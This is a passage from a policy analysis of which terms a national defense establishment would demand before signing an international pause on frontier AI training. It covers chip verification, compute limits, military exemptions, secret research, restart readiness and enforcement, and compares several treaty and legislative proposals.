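The pause holds if the side that complied can respond before a secret project closes its lead, provided that it moves at least as fast as the secret project once it restarts. If the response takes nine months, the pause holds unless the secret project runs more than about a third faster than the pre-pause pace. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving at about twice its earlier rate. A secret project would have far fewer chips than Anthropic, but a careful planner could not rule out one that fast.

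The size of lead that matters also shrinks as decisive advantage gets closer. If a one-month lead were enough, the cheater would need only seven months of progress, and the pause would fail even at the old pace. Several other terms each change one of these numbers. For example, readiness to restart shortens the response, and a larger initial lead lengthens the breakout.

### What inspectors can check now

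Inspectors need to find the chips and find out what the chips are doing, and they are much closer to being able to do the first. The MIRI draft would ban any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than models near the frontier used in mid-2025. Operators would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the limit. The table extends their figure to larger sites and to a model that needs 1,000 times as much computation.

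| H100-equivalent chips at one site | How hard to find | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Very hard | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Intelligence agencies can probably do it | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 3 hours | 4 months |

Training a very large model from scratch in violation of the treaty would require a site that foreign agencies could probably find. A smaller site could exceed the treaty limit within days, but the resulting model would be far behind the frontier.

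Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, report that about 99 percent of AI computing power sits in large data centers that governments could declare. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the remaining 1 percent would be 200,000 chips, which could finish the larger run in two months if one government gathered them in one place. Kokotajlo also says that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with open ones. That is reassuring only if the open projects are still training, because even a slow covert project would gain ground during a full halt.

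For the second job, Scher and colleagues suggest on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and meters for power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work to check the results. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

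The best tool would be a mechanism inside the chip that reports what the chip is doing or shuts it down, so that inspectors could work remotely. Scher and colleagues expected it would take two to five years to develop one that could resist a capable government, and knew of no significant recent progress. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project was still urging governments to develop network taps and equipment that restricts existing chips to running finished models. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also includes faster work on verification between countries that distrust each other.

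The AI Futures Project warns that if a pause began before verification tools were ready, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips. Soldiers who rely on commercial data centers could then lose their AI too. A defense ministry therefore has a reason to fund verification research even if it hopes never to use the results.

Inspectors would also face a harder task in a late pause than in an early one. Scher and colleagues write that checking that nobody is training a new model is much easier than checking that an existing model is not doing dangerous work. Once existing models can do AI research well, inspectors have to watch how people use them as well as whether anyone trains new ones, which would require far more intrusive checks. This is a large part of why MIRI wants governments to stop early.

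Politics could slow inspectors down even if the technology worked. The MIRI draft gives a country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, far less than the two months for a decision in the example. But a surprise inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, though no member has ever requested one.

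### Systems already in service

Commanders would want a written guarantee that they could keep the AI they already use, because they now depend on it for combat as well as paperwork. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil service had more than 2 million users in one week, and AI helped choose targets throughout the campaign against Iran.

A defense establishment would need permission to update its models as well as run them, because today's models would not stay useful for long. In Ukraine, drone makers on both sides have had to keep changing their software as the enemy's jamming changed. A targeting model needs further training when the enemy builds new decoys. The MIRI draft allows up to 10^23 operations of additional training on an existing model, which 1,000 H100s could do in a little over a day. That may be enough for routine updates, but above 10^22 operations, inspectors from both the United States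 and China would have to be present, see the code and data, and approve the run. The Pentagon would not show Chinese inspectors how it trains a targeting model, so it would have to keep each update below that level or negotiate another rule.

Cyber defense is harder to exempt because the same model can find flaws for defenders to fix or attackers to exploit. Defenders would not get a better model during a pause, but they could use the time. When Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model, it moved more staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The count does not measure how serious the problems were.

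A government could abuse this exemption by using its existing models to design their successors and calling the work defense. The exemption would therefore have to cover military uses but exclude AI research, which is the distinction inspectors find hardest to check.

### Research in secret

Defense officials would want their laboratories to keep working for the same reasons as in 1963, to keep good scientists and avoid surprises. This term would harm safety more than any other. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third each year. After two years of research, it would fall to a ninth. The 16-chip cluster that needed two years to match a 10^24-operation model could then do so in about 80 days, so the treaty's limits would restrict capability much less than when governments signed it.

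The MIRI draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, while allowing work on specific applications such as drug discovery. To check compliance, governments could interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think only a few hundred people may be critical. But they admit a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a completely different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

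Military laboratories could continue some secret work without undermining the pause, such as protecting model weights, testing what existing models can do and learning to detect foreign projects. The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would struggle to separate safety research from research that improves models, since most projects do some of both. It suggests making companies publish their safety work, so that any company that hid a model improvement in it would have to share that improvement with competitors. A weapons laboratory would refuse to publish, so it would need some other limit, perhaps a small fixed share of computing power and a list of permitted topics.

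### Readiness to restart

After the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, American commanders wanted to be able to restart their own tests quickly. AI companies would find restarting easier than the test crews did, because their chips would still be running existing models for customers and most of their engineers would still have work. Anthropic's postponement, from November until at least January, suggests that a company can delay a training run for weeks without losing the team, but no company has tried a year-long delay.

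Staying ready to resume AI development makes the end of a pause less safe. If data centers keep growing during a long agreement, companies could return to training with far more computing power than before, and the AI Futures Project fears that progress would then be extremely fast. Developers could also generate training data in advance. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could limit global production of AI chips while allowing replacements for old chips and modest growth.

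Preparing to restart training looks like preparing to cheat on the pause. If one side keeps a cluster idle for an emergency, the other has to plan for a sudden training run. A defense ministry could accept rules that ban reserve clusters and data stockpiles but let it keep staff, code and existing chips ready.

### Keeping the lead

A country that is ahead will want a pause to leave it ahead. Amodei has proposed coordinating with China while keeping export controls, and says that pacing need not sacrifice America's lead. A larger lead would also make the pause more stable. If the rival in the earlier example started 12 months behind instead of six, it would need 18 months of progress. Even at twice the old pace, that would take nine months, as long as the response would take.

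But the rival has to agree. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The harder the US defense establishment insists on keeping the American lead, the more reason China has to refuse a deal, or to sign one and cheat.

Negotiators could try to narrow their disagreement by choosing a lead that both sides can measure. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) proposes that export rules protect America's lead in total computing power instead of keeping China's chips a generation behind. A pause could use the same measure, since inspectors would be counting chips anyway. China could then buy better chips within an agreed total of computing power. If the agreement also let the lead shrink on a schedule, China would not have to accept being behind permanently,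 but each step would shorten the breakout time.

### A short term that governments can renew

Officials fear being stuck in an agreement that has stopped working. A short term addresses that fear and makes the pause less dependent on inspectors. A cheat that starts six months behind and works at twice the pre-pause pace could make ten months of progress during a five-month pause. It would then be four months ahead, which is less than the six-month lead that matters, even if nobody detected the cheating. A ministry might therefore sign a five-month pause before it trusted the inspectors.

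A defense establishment could not simply renew the pause on the same reasoning, because a project that cheats keeps its gains. After two five-month terms, the same project would have made 20 months of progress and be 14 months ahead. Before each renewal, governments would need good evidence about the whole period since the pause began.

Five months is also very little time to make AI safe. Scher and colleagues think that even five years might not be enough, and Lifland expects that getting the risk very low would take many years. If the pause had an expiry date, both sides would schedule large training runs for the day after. One remedy is a pause that continues unless a government gives notice, with a notice period shorter than the breakout time.

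### Enforcement by the military

The Joint Chiefs doubted in 1963 that the United States would act on a violation even if it found one, so a defense ministry might want authority to act, which the MIRI draft provides. If there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, a member country would be allowed to sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by force. Force would be a last resort, and the attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

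A ministry would probably welcome the power to bomb or sabotage data centers in a small country outside the agreement, but reject its use against its own country. By signing, Washington would promise not to retaliate if China bombed an American data center under these rules, and Beijing would promise the same. Enforcement by sabotage could also start the war it was meant to avoid. The ministries could still take on less dangerous work, such as tracking foreign chips and guarding data centers. An agreement would also need inspectors from outside the intelligence agencies to check the agencies' evidence.

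### Proposals that a ministry might sign

A defense establishment could accept Dario Amodei's November plan most easily, largely because it would not pause AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". He suggests that after developing a significantly more capable model, a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The armed forces could use the model in the meantime, so they might have it before its developer could use it to build a successor.

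The plan would cause only a short delay. Lifland's modeling suggests that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. Neither wait would bind China, although Amodei wants coordination with Beijing and praised a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House agreed on with China in September.

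The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, comes closer to a pause. According to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A defense ministry could probably accept the bill if the limits did not cover classified work, but that exemption would remove much of the bill's value in a late pause. Most of its measures would also not take effect for 18 months, three times the length of the six-month breakout in the example. The bill would also leave China free to continue.

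The MIRI draft binds both countries and goes furthest on verification. It makes some concessions to the military, since existing models could keep running and military sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. But it has no fixed end, and it acknowledges giving up America's technological lead. Before leaving, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large AI clusters. The Chiefs wanted to be able to withdraw without undue delay, so no ministry that agreed with them could sign the draft.

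Plan A comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)*, countries declare their computing power and stop all new training, then negotiate, and later resume training under rules that require companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. These rules would prevent defense ministries from doing secret research, but would also relieve each ministry of the fear that the other was doing it.

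Plan A also has an unusual answer to the problem of restarting: each side could destroy the other's new computing power if the deal collapsed. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, they could use kill switches or attack data centers built in third countries. American data centers might be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Only chips added after the deal would be at risk, so armed forces could run their existing systems on older chips. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that these exposed data centers would tempt each side to strike first or react to a false alarm. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan has almost no procedures for deciding anything once both sides can see and destroy each other's chips.

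Goldstein and Salib focus more on how to get China to agree. They want the United States to be ready to throttle China's AI development and to use that threat to win a deal that slows both countries. A defense ministry would like the leverage, but once China accepted, it would have to give up throttling and therefore part of the American lead.

| Proposal | Does it bind China? | What happens to secret research | Could a defense ministry sign it? |
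|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's November plan | No | Continues, with a wait before new models can help | Yes, but it only slows AI slightly |
| SAFE AI Act draft | No | The government could limit its pace | Probably, if it exempts classified work |
| MIRI draft | Yes | Bans most of it | No, mainly because of the exit rules |
| Plan A | Yes | Companies would have to publish it | Not without large changes |
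| Goldstein and Salib's bargain | Yes | Depends on the deal | Possibly, if it trusts the inspectors |

### Whether so many exemptions leave anything to stop

Someone who wants a real halt could object that a pause with all these exemptions would stop nothing. That would be true if a defense ministry got every term in its loosest form, because classified projects would continue the work that companies had stopped.

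The terms do not all weaken a pause to the same degree. If armed forces keep their existing models, stay ready to restart and agree to renew the pause every few months, the most capable model in the world can still be the same at the end of the pause as at the beginning. Secret work on better models would change that. Lifland's estimate for Anthropic gives an idea of how much continued research could weaken a pause. The company postponed a large training run by at least six weeks but let its research continue, and Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or perhaps slightly more. At the same ratio, a year-long ban on only large training runs would delay them by about three weeks. The delay would probably be longer, because researchers eventually need large runs to make full use of their ideas, but still far less than a year.

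A ministry could therefore keep most of its terms if it gave up training more capable models in classified facilities and using existing models to design new ones. It and its rival would both lose the chance of a secret breakthrough.

Even a pause with too many exemptions might be useful as a rehearsal. The AI Futures Project recommends trying out moderate limits now, so that governments and auditors learn how to enforce strict ones. But the exemptions could remain in place after the rehearsal ends. The 1963 test ban treaty exempted underground nuclear tests, and the United States continued them for 29 years.
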